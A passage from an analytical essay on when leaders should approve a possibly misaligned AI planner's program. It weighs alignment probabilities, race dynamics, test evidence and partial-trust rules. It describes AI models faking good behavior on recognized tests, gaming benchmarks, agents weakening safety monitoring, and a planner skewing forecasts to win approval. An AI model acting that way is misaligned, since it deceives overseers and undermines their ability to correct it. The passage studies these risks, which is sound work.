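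At 80 percent confidence and r = 0.30, approving the program carries a 22 percent risk and refusing it carries a 30 percent risk, so the program passes the comparison but fails a 10 percent ceiling. The leadership could not approve it on its own authority and would have to take the case to the government, which could give permission or restrain the rival instead. If restraining the rival reduced r to 0.10, refusing the program would be less than half as risky as approving it.

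## When every competitor makes the same argument

A developer that follows the relative standard takes its rivals' behavior as given, but its rivals may be following the same standard. Each developer then approves its own plan partly because the others will probably approve theirs, and so creates the danger that the others cite.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have comparable planners, and each planner has proposed a program to secure the world. Each developer thinks its own planner is 75 percent likely to be aligned and the other's only 50 percent. With m at 0.90 and e at 0.05, A calculates the risk of approving its plan as

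(0.25 × 0.90) + (0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 0.26

A calculates the risk of refusing from the figures in the running case and gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30. Approval looks safer, so A approves. B does the same calculation with the names swapped and also approves.

The two developers can't both be right, because each thinks its own planner is the better one. The average of A's and B's confidence in either planner is about 62 percent. Suppose that is the true figure for both. Approving then carries a 37 percent risk and refusing a 23 percent risk, so each developer has chosen the more dangerous option while sincerely believing it was safer. If both programs went ahead, neither stopped the other, and their failures were independent, the total risk would be about 61 percent. If both developers had refused, neither would have faced any danger from the other.

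The problem is with the inputs to the comparison, not the comparison itself. With these numbers, a developer with a single rival can justify approval on safety grounds only if it thinks its own planner is more likely to be aligned than the rival's. If A is 75 percent confident that its own planner is aligned, it would have to put the chance that B's is aligned below about 56 percent.

### Bias toward one's own system

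Karnofsky's warning that developers will easily convince themselves their own systems are safer therefore applies to the number that matters most. Some of the gap between A's two estimates may be justified, because A has tested its own planner and knows B's mainly by reputation, and in the running case B really is less careful. But if testing raised A's confidence in its planner from 50 to 75 percent, A should expect that B has run some similar tests with similarly encouraging results.

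Carlsmith asked in 2022 why anyone would deploy a misaligned system. He answered that it depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system and which harms and benefits they count. He worries about systems that are very useful and behave well in every test. He doesn't expect people to deploy systems that obviously misbehave, since those wouldn't be much use. To illustrate, he imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or win elections for people in return for food and entertainment. Even people who distrusted the chimpanzees would find it hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic, or while a competitor was using them.

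The harms that decision-makers ignore mostly fall on other people. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the benefit and everyone shares the harm. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because an AI catastrophe could kill the decision-makers too. But a single deployment may add only a little to the total risk, and some people will accept a small chance of dying for a large gain in money or power.

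This can make progress in safety backfire. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. In the running case, the break-even probability is 71 percent. Suppose the prospect of profit makes a developer willing to approve at 60 percent. A new safety technique that raises the developer's confidence from 55 to 65 percent would lead it to approve a plan it would otherwise have refused, accepting a 35 percent risk of catastrophe when refusing carried a 30 percent risk.

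### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose all the developers were unbiased and cared only about the common good. They would still make mistakes, and it takes only one of them to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any member of a group can take some action alone, the group will take it too often. If each of N members has an independent probability q of wrongly judging the action worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does is

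1 - (1 - q)^N

If five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a plan, the chance that at least one does so is 1 - 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. A plan that nobody should have approved will probably go ahead, even though each developer is right four times out of five. If all five relied on the same evaluator and always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 20 percent.

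The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder corrects for this by asking what the item is likely to be worth if nobody else would pay as much. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar correction, which here means a developer should ask how good its plan is likely to be if everyone else in its position would refuse it.

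The correction can be large. Suppose five developers consider the same plan, which is equally likely to be sound or harmful, and each judges it correctly 80 percent of the time. A developer that likes the plan should be 80 percent confident in it. If it learns that one of the others rejected the plan, its confidence should fall to 50 percent, and if all four others rejected it, to less than 2 percent. In practice each developer would be judging its own planner's plan, so one developer's refusal tells another less than this suggests, though it still tells it something because their planners come from similar training methods. A rival's refusal also gives a developer another reason to refuse, because it lowers the risk from rivals.

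Group vetoes have the opposite problem. If every developer and government had to approve a plan, the most pessimistic of them would decide, and one party's error could block a good plan. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite the UN Security Council veto as an example.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the advice to conform, and points out that Bostrom and his coauthors concede that history doesn't clearly support it. People who acted without society's consent have often turned out to be right. This is a good reason not to apply the advice to every new invention or leaked document. But history is much weaker evidence about acts that might end the world, because nobody would survive to record a failure.

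### Races without mistakes

Competition can also produce danger when nobody has made a mistake. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

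A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on enmity, which ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The equilibrium is the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally safe rival, is worth s × enmity. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has just added d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × enmity/μ = 1/n, which gives

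s = μ/(n × enmity)

or full safety if this is above 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. So does more enmity. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing have no particular reason to fear a close rival. When capabilities are public, a leader who sees someone just behind cuts safety until the rival can no longer gain by cutting its own. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

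Zero enmity would remove the danger in this model, but only because all the teams are then equally safe or can expect each other to be. A team that doesn't care who wins, but thinks its own AI has a 75 percent chance of working and a rival's has 50 percent, still gains 0.25 by winning. It would have the same incentive if it trusted both AIs equally, at 75 percent, and had an enmity of one third. So a developer that cares only about safety can behave like one that wants to win, if it distrusts its rivals' AI enough.

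*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) disputes the earlier result about information. In the earlier model, the tiniest advantage guarantees victory, whereas this paper lets the weaker team sometimes win by luck. Public information can then make the race safer, because teams that find they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when teams find they are close. The original result holds only if small leads nearly always decide the race. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the losers' safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers take fewer precautions and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

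How far behind a team is also affects how much risk it will take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when enmity is high, the most dangerous competitor is one that is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners. A competitor far behind gives up, and one that catches up has less reason to gamble. This is worrying in the running case, because the rival is only months behind. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because it tempts competitors to deploy more dangerous versions. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk, and competitors with more enmity reach that level sooner.

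### When competitors hold back

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to superintelligence face a trust dilemma. Both would rather hold back than race, but if one races, the other would rather race too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

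A and B are in a trust dilemma only while they hold their mistaken beliefs. If A is sure that B will refuse, refusing carries no risk from B, while approving carries a 26 percent risk. If A is sure that B will deploy, refusing carries a 37.5 percent risk and approving is safer. The two options are equally risky when B has a 70 percent chance of deploying. If A and B use the accurate estimate of 62 percent for both planners, the dilemma disappears, because refusing is safer even if B is certain to deploy.

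Several recent papers examine when self-interest is enough to produce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose from moment to moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk only pacing is. The result is fairly encouraging because the firms care only about profit, but they also know exactly how large the risk is. Firms that underestimated it could race when better-informed firms would slow down.

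The danger may have to be very high before racing stops being stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified version of its game in which each player must always be safe or always be unsafe. In that version, mutual safety becomes stable only when the maximum risk from unsafe play reaches about 52 percent, and mutual unsafe play remains stable up to about 92 percent. These thresholds depend on the game's payoffs and are not estimates for real companies.

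Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but add a case that neither side would call a race, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard carries on because it sees a chance to overtake. They think a mutual moratorium is currently possible only under narrow conditions, but that these are becoming more likely as governments and the public take the danger more seriously.

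*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. The disagreement seems to be about whether holding back can prevent the catastrophe. A player might as well be first if somebody else is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. But if there is a real chance that nobody else will, the harm no longer cancels out, and a greater danger is a stronger reason to wait.

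In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rejects the idea that everyone would slow down if the others did, because too many of those involved want to race. Reassuring a developer that wants to race about its rivals wouldn't slow it down. The developer would have to change its mind about the danger, or a government would have to stop it.

### Agreements that change the answer

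Two researchers who extended Karnofsky's Magma scenario proposed that leading developers agree in advance to deploy whichever system turns out to be most aligned, whoever built it. Luck plays a large part in alignment, so the most careful developer won't always build the most aligned system. They imagine one firm with a 10 percent chance of building an aligned AI and another with a 4 percent chance. After testing its own system, the first firm may well prefer the second firm's.

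Suppose the first firm's test passes 90 percent of aligned systems and 20 percent of misaligned ones. Its system has a 73 percent chance of failing, which would lower the probability that it is aligned from 10 percent to about 1 percent, below the other firm's 4 percent. If the system passes, that probability rises to 33 percent. Without an agreement, the first firm would be tempted to explain away a failure.

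An agreement like this would suit A and B fairly well, since each would have to take a test it might fail. But it has to include the option of deploying neither system, because the better of two dangerous planners may still be too dangerous. Choosing the planner with the higher score also favors whichever is better at passing tests, including by deception.

A mutual pause works differently, by lowering the chance that a rival deploys anything. How far it has to lower that chance depends on how confident the developer is in its own planner. If the rival's planner is 50 percent likely to be aligned, refusing becomes the safer choice at these levels:

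| Confidence in own planner | Risk of approving | Refuse if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 26% | 70% |
| 80% | 22% | 59% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 36% |
| 95% | 9% | 25% |

At 75 percent confidence, even a weak agreement would change the answer, because it only has to lower the rival's chance of deploying from 80 percent to below 70. The agreement would have to be much stronger to change the answer for a very confident developer. If inspectors could catch and stop 60 percent of attempts to break a pause, the rival's chance of deploying would fall to 32 percent and r to 0.12, so even a developer that was 90 percent confident should refuse.

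An agreement among only some competitors can still be useful. The earlier estimate combined a 70 percent chance that an American rival deploys with a one-in-three chance that a Chinese one does. If a domestic agreement cut the American figure to 10 percent, the chance that at least one deploys would fall to 40 percent and r to 0.15. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less advanced models to copy or steal.

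Interest in such agreements grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

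The evaluators would have roughly the access that employees have, and would check training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking an agreement. Access during training would address this problem, while access only to finished models would come too late.

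Verification between countries is harder. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to confirm that the others had stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research but leave current applications alone. They make verification central to the agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

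The obstacles to a slowdown are partly commercial. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies may also be illegal without the government's help. A leadership should therefore be careful about lowering r when its rivals have only endorsed a slowdown in public. It has better grounds once somebody can check that they have slowed down.

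### If no agreement holds

A developer that can't get an agreement should first correct its confidence in its planner. Ideally, an outside body would test both planners in the same way. If that isn't possible, the developer can ask what a well-informed rival would say about its planner and move its estimate partway toward that answer. If this lowers A's confidence from 75 to 62 percent, A should approve its planner's plan only if it thinks B's planner is less than about 38 percent likely to be aligned.

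That correction won't always lead to refusal. Suppose A has two rivals whose planners are exactly as good as its own, and each rival poses an independent 23 percent risk. Together they pose a risk of about 40 percent, compared with 37 percent for approving A's plan. A could then argue for approval without thinking itself better than its rivals. But all three could make the same argument, and all would be safer if none of them acted on it.

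A should therefore consider how its refusal would affect the others. If B is approving its plan mainly because it fears A's, A can remove that reason by refusing publicly and letting outsiders verify the refusal. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that B is sincere and would then stop, and that otherwise B still has an 80 percent chance of deploying. B's chance of deploying falls to 40 percent and r to 0.15, well below the 26 percent risk that A originally calculated for approval. A can offer to keep refusing for as long as B does, and reconsider if B goes ahead. A would lose some of its lead time, and the offer won't work on a rival that simply wants to win. But a developer that claims its rivals are racing only out of fear can't consistently claim that nothing it does could make them stop.

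## Evidence that a planner is aligned

Every calculation so far has used an assumed value for p, the probability that the planner is aligned. The leadership in the running case must estimate p from evidence, mainly that the planner has behaved well in every test. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a misaligned planner would have behaved just as well.

### What a passed test adds

Suppose the leadership starts out 70 percent confident that its planner is aligned. An aligned planner passes a certain test 99 percent of the time. A misaligned planner that wants people to trust it also tries to pass, and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the leadership's confidence after a pass:

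(0.70 × 0.99)/(0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.72

The numerator is the chance that the planner is aligned and passes, and the denominator is the chance that it passes at all. If a misaligned planner would pass only 10 percent of the time, the same formula gives a 96 percent chance that a planner that passes is aligned. The planner did the same thing in both cases, so the results differ only because of the assumption about how often a misaligned planner would pass.

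| Confidence before the test | After a pass, if 90% of misaligned planners pass | After a pass, if 10% of misaligned planners pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 52% |
| 30% | 32% | 81% |
| 50% | 52% | 91% |
| 70% | 72% | 96% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

The easy test may still be worth running, because a failure would cut the leadership's confidence from 70 to 19 percent. But about 96 percent of planners would pass it, so a pass would raise that confidence only slightly.

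Passing the easy test could still change the decision. At r = 0.30 the break-even probability is 71 percent, so a pass raises the leadership's confidence from just below the threshold to just above it, even though the risk of approval falls only from 30.5 to 28.8 percent. Anyone who heard that the developer approved the program after a successful test would probably think the test had shown much more.

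More tests of the same kind add less confidence than independent tests would, because a planner that can recognize one test can probably recognize the next. Suppose four in five misaligned planners can spot any test and pass it as often as an aligned planner would, while the rest pass half the time. Ten passes in a row would then raise the leadership's confidence from 70 to only 74 percent, compared with 86 percent if each result were independent. A thousand more passes would leave it at 74 percent, because the first ten would have ruled out nearly all the misaligned planners that can't spot tests, and the others pass as often as aligned ones.

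Passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment if the developer retrains the planner after every failure and tests it again. Suppose a misaligned planner has a 10 percent chance of passing, and retraining never changes its aims but gives it another 10 percent chance. It will pass within ten rounds 65 percent of the time. A pass on the first round would raise confidence in the planner's alignment from 70 to 96 percent, but a pass at the end of this process raises it only to 78 percent. Retraining might also fix the planner's aims, but to find out whether it has, the developer needs another test that it has never trained against.

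Published alignment results are already hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report scores on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

To estimate what share of misaligned planners would pass their tests, researchers can train models to have hidden bad aims and count how many the tests catch. This is far better than guessing, but these models are weaker than the planner and acquired their aims differently.

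### What outside reviewers could establish in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are probably not dangerously misaligned. Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that runs through all their behavior. It gives four grounds: its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and its assessment of their alignment. It judges that no single ground supports a rating stronger than "unlikely", and that two support only "somewhat unlikely".

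Several moderate pieces of evidence can reasonably support a strong conclusion if they are fairly independent. But if models often realize they are being tested, several of those pieces could fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

Ratings in words are also hard to compare with a break-even probability. Suppose the leadership's staff told it that misalignment was "very unlikely". If they meant 5 percent, p would be 95 percent, and if they meant 15 percent, p would be 85 percent. At r = 0.30, the leadership should approve the plan either way. At r = 0.10, p must be at least 94 percent, so the leadership should approve only if the staff meant 5 percent.

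In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

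The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Their conclusion would be little help to the leadership in the running case, because a model's limited capability keeps m low but is little evidence about p. Suppose a model is as likely to be misaligned as not, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. Misalignment then adds a risk of 0.05 percent, which a reviewer can accurately call low. If the leadership has the same 50 percent confidence in a superhuman planner whose m is 0.90, approving its plan carries a risk of about 47 percent. Reviewers could therefore report low risk many times without anyone measuring p, and those reassuring reports could end just when people need to know it.

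That reason for confidence has been weakening for a while. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on limited capabilities. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognizes tests could weaken the assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

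Good behavior in current models isn't enough to show that a future planner will be aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), told colleagues at Anthropic that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future systems. He would probably choose the considered values of one current model, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical human, though he thought it a close call.

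Giving reviewers more access would help, but access alone wouldn't produce a value for p. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data for its November study of research speed, yet much of the confidential evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Research speed is presumably easier to measure than a system's aims. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and evaluators to produce and publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that scientists with less to gain from speed can draw their own conclusions.

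### Incidents as evidence about base rates

Another way to estimate p is to look at how often similar systems have gone wrong. In September, Cotra wrote about a recent wave of misalignment incidents, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But incidents don't translate directly into a value for p, because their causes can be unclear. For example, a developer might report that two of its agents weakened its safety monitoring during routine work, and suspect, without being sure, that they were just too determined to finish their tasks.

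These two cases would be more relevant to the planner than an ordinary software error, because a misaligned planner would also have reason to weaken monitoring. But their significance depends on how many jobs the agents ran. Two cases would be alarming among 200 long jobs and much less so among two million. The developer could also report only the cases it knew about, and an agent that weakens its monitoring is harder to catch.

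The better the innocent explanation accounts for such incidents, the less they should lower the leadership's confidence. Suppose the incidents were twice as likely if current training methods would make the leadership's planner misaligned than if they would make it aligned. The leadership's confidence should then fall from 70 to 54 percent. If the incidents were only 1.2 times as likely, it should fall to 66 percent. Because rivals train their systems in similar ways, the incidents would also be a reason to raise r, which lowers the threshold.

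It is also reasonable to be skeptical of research that reports misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies attributing humanlike misbehavior to AI models need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. If they are right, leaders shouldn't conclude that their planner is misaligned merely because many papers describe models as deceptive. But weaknesses in those studies wouldn't be evidence that the planner is aligned.

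### Judging an AI like a person

After months of working with a planner that is patient, admits its mistakes and never seems evasive, the leadership might come to trust it as they would a colleague. This kind of judgment works tolerably well on people because many get nervous when they lie, and humans have had a very long time to learn each other's signs of dishonesty. Humans have no such history with AI, and developers also train it on human approval, which rewards it for seeming trustworthy whether or not it is.

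Suppose honest people seem at ease 90 percent of the time and liars 50 percent. By Bayes's rule, seeing someone at ease should then raise confidence in their honesty from, say, 70 percent to 81 percent. But if training makes aligned and misaligned planners seem at ease equally often, seeing a planner at ease should leave confidence in its alignment at 70 percent, however strong the impression.

Tests of skill have a similar weakness. A law firm can learn more from a bar exam about a human applicant than about an AI, because humans who can answer the questions nearly always have related abilities that the exam doesn't cover, and an AI may lack them. Some image classifiers, for example, correctly label ordinary photographs but make absurd mistakes after someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. This may be because they rely on concepts foreign to us, though the fault may lie only in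 how they process images.

In some ways an AI is easier to examine than a person. Researchers can run thousands of copies through the same situation, change one detail at a time and inspect the computations that produced an answer, although they still struggle to interpret those computations. Better interpretation could provide evidence that is much harder for a misaligned planner to fake than good behavior.

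### What a developer would have to show before deferring

A developer that wants AIs to take over its safety work could try to show that they would do it at least as safely as the people they replace. The AIs would need the same skills as those people, including anticipating threats and noticing where they might be wrong. The developer could probably test for these skills with the methods employers use, such as trial projects. It would also have to show that the AIs will behave as they did in tests once people can no longer check them.

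The most direct argument that a planner is aligned is that the AIs doing the planning aren't faking good behavior and won't start to. Nobody can test them in advance on the equivalent of years of work, so the AIs would test each other on slightly harder tasks at each step. If they find and repair small faults as they go, errors needn't accumulate. Nobody knows whether alignment faults can be corrected this way. And if the first AIs are already faking, they can pass the fault on to every later one.

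Other arguments for relying on AIs don't require them to be aligned. A developer could set them up so that sabotage requires many of them to cooperate, and reward any that report a plot. Hated dictators have stayed in power for years because their opponents couldn't coordinate, but AIs with the same training may coordinate much more easily. The developer could also assign AIs under close supervision to research whether to hand over control, with people checking samples of the work, until more research under human supervision seems unlikely to change the answer. This depends on people being able to judge the samples.

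For the running case, requiring an AI reviewer only to match human oversight may be too weak a standard. If human reviewers can't follow the planner's program, an AI that reviews it equally badly would meet the standard. That result might justify replacing the human reviewers with the AI, but it wouldn't justify approving the program.

In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says that besides not scheming, the AIs must faithfully pursue people's interests on huge, open-ended tasks that nobody can check, and must have good judgment in areas where the world gives little feedback.

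He hopes the first AIs, which he doesn't expect to be perfect, can be good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned. He calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but much less sure how hard it is to reach. Even the AIs might struggle to tell whether they had reached it.

For most of the post, though, Greenblatt assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and he sets aside other problems that could make tests misleading, such as an AI that behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. These problems are why a pass in the earlier example was such weak evidence. His guess of a better than 90 percent chance of success with about a month of lead time therefore applies only if the hardest questions about p have favorable answers.

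Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the AIs aren't scheming and, if they aren't, an 80 percent chance that they are otherwise good enough to defer to. Multiplying these by his 90 percent gives a 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 50 percent, chance of success. If every failure were a catastrophe, deferring would be much riskier than refusing at r = 0.30. To do better than refusing, the developer would have to be more than 97 percent confident that the AIs weren't scheming.

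### When the planner supplies the numbers

The leadership may well ask the planner to help with the estimates, since it is the best forecaster available. Developers already use their models in a related way. Anthropic's August report included a review by Claude, its own model, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it is least useful if the model is misaligned, which is the possibility the assessment is meant to examine.

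The post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* cites a meta-analysis which concluded that AI systems can already match humans at persuasion, though the post notes that there is publication bias in such research. If a planner could argue equally well for a true estimate and a false one, the leadership would learn nothing from finding its argument convincing.

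A planner could mislead people without an obvious sales pitch. The same post describes a politician whose AI misleads him even though believing it seems reasonable at every step. The AI is nearly always right, and when he once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely accuses his longtime adviser of disloyalty. His staff, a think tank and letters from voters all seem to confirm the accusation, but much of what they tell him also comes from AI. When he asks for the opposing evidence, the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments.

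A misaligned planner could get its program approved without making any claim about its own alignment. It would only have to make the rivals look somewhat more dangerous, and leaders could easily mistake a forecast about rivals for neutral information. A leadership that is 60 percent confident that the planner is aligned should refuse at r = 0.30, but at r = 0.40 the threshold falls to 59 percent and the leadership should approve.

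To see how much to discount such a forecast, suppose r has a 40 percent chance of being 0.60 and a 60 percent chance of being 0.10, which gives an average of 0.30. An aligned planner knows the true value and reports it. A misaligned planner always reports 0.60 to win approval. The leadership is 70 percent confident that its planner is aligned, and the planner reports 0.60.

If the leadership simply believes the report, approval looks much safer than refusal, with a risk of about 30 percent rather than 60. But a misaligned planner was certain to give this report and an aligned one was not, so the report should lower the leadership's confidence in the planner's alignment from 70 to 48 percent. Because the report may be false, the leadership's estimate of r, the risk of refusing, should rise only to 44 percent. Approval now carries a 49 percent risk, so the leadership should refuse. The planner's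 forecasts are useful mainly to people who already have good reason to trust it. With an initial confidence of 90 percent, the leadership should still approve, because the risk is 23 percent with approval and 53 percent with refusal.

The leadership can protect itself by getting r from evidence that doesn't pass through the planner, such as satellite images of rivals' data centers. The post on persuasion also suggests using AIs with conflicting goals to expose each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories through which copies of one AI could coordinate. Its author doubts that any of this solves the problem, partly because people who stop to check their AI will fall behind people who don't.

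### When p could be on either side of the threshold

An honest estimate of p will often be a wide range. Suppose the leadership's advisers start out 50 to 85 percent confident that the planner is aligned, and think a misaligned planner would pass their test between 10 and 90 percent of the time. If the planner passes, p could be anywhere from 52 to 98 percent.

That may still be precise enough to decide whether to approve a plan. At r = 0.60 the break-even probability is 35 percent, so every value in the range justifies approval, while at r = 0.05 none does. But at r = 0.30 the break-even probability is 71 percent, which falls inside the range, and sensible people could disagree about whether to approve.

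The evidence gives no reason to prefer the midpoint, 75 percent, though someone who goes by expected value might use it and approve. Leaders could therefore settle on 75 percent if they want to approve the plan, or 65 percent if they want to refuse it, without making an obvious mistake.

If r is known, a cautious decision-maker who judges each option by its worst case would again refuse, since approval carries a 45 percent risk when p is 52 percent. Another cautious decision-maker might try to avoid the larger mistake, which would mean approving. Approving when p is 52 percent adds about 15 percentage points of risk compared with refusing, while refusing when p is 98 percent adds about 23 compared with approving. Caution alone therefore doesn't determine whether the leadership should approve.

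An evidence-seeker would look for the main source of the wide range, which here is uncertainty about how often a misaligned planner would pass the test. If experiments on deliberately misaligned models showed convincingly that only 10 percent would pass, p would lie between 91 and 98 percent, and the other decision-makers would all approve. If 90 percent would pass, p would still lie between 52 and 86 percent, and running the same test again would be mostly a waste of time. The evidence-seeker would then look for a test that a misaligned planner couldn't recognize, for as long as the lead time made the search worthwhile.

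## Partial trust in a possibly misaligned adviser

Leaders who don't trust their planner enough to approve its whole program may still be able to use some of its advice, just as a shopper might believe a salesman about which fridge is quieter but ignore him about the extended warranty. Economists and philosophers have recently worked out how far this approach can work when the adviser is an AI that may be misaligned.

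### Believing moderate claims and discounting extreme ones

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models a person who must act without knowing some fact, and an adviser who has evidence about it. With probability α, the adviser is aligned and honestly reports what its evidence implies. Otherwise it is misaligned and may report anything. The person knows α but not which kind of adviser she has. She looks for the rule for responding to advice that does best on average if a misaligned adviser always gives the most damaging advice it can. Dworczak and Smolin assume the worst because nobody can rule out any particular output from a misaligned system, not because they think such systems are malicious.

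They prove that the best rule always has the same form. The person takes reports inside a "trust region" at face value and treats any report outside it as if it were the closest one inside.

Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order more tests for a patient. She has interviewed the patient, and an AI has analyzed an x-ray. Each arrives at a probability that the patient is sick, and each is equally likely to arrive at any value from 0 to 100 percent. Testing a healthy patient is as bad as failing to test a sick one. If α is above one half, the lower end of the trust region is

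(√((1 - α)(1 + 2α)) - (1 - α))/(2α)

and the upper end is 1 minus this.

| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none (she ignores the AI) |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the AI is 75 percent likely to be aligned and reports a 99 percent chance that the patient is sick, while the doctor's own evidence suggests 30 percent. If she trusted the AI completely, she would combine the two into a 98 percent chance and order the tests. Under the rule, she treats the report as 64 percent, which lowers the combined chance to 43 percent, so she doesn't order them. She discounts extreme reports because an aligned AI rarely has such strong evidence, while a misaligned one would make extreme claims whenever she would believe them.

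The leadership in the running case has a harder problem than the doctor because its reviewers can't follow the program, so they have little evidence of their own to weigh against the planner's.

### Why the number of possible answers matters

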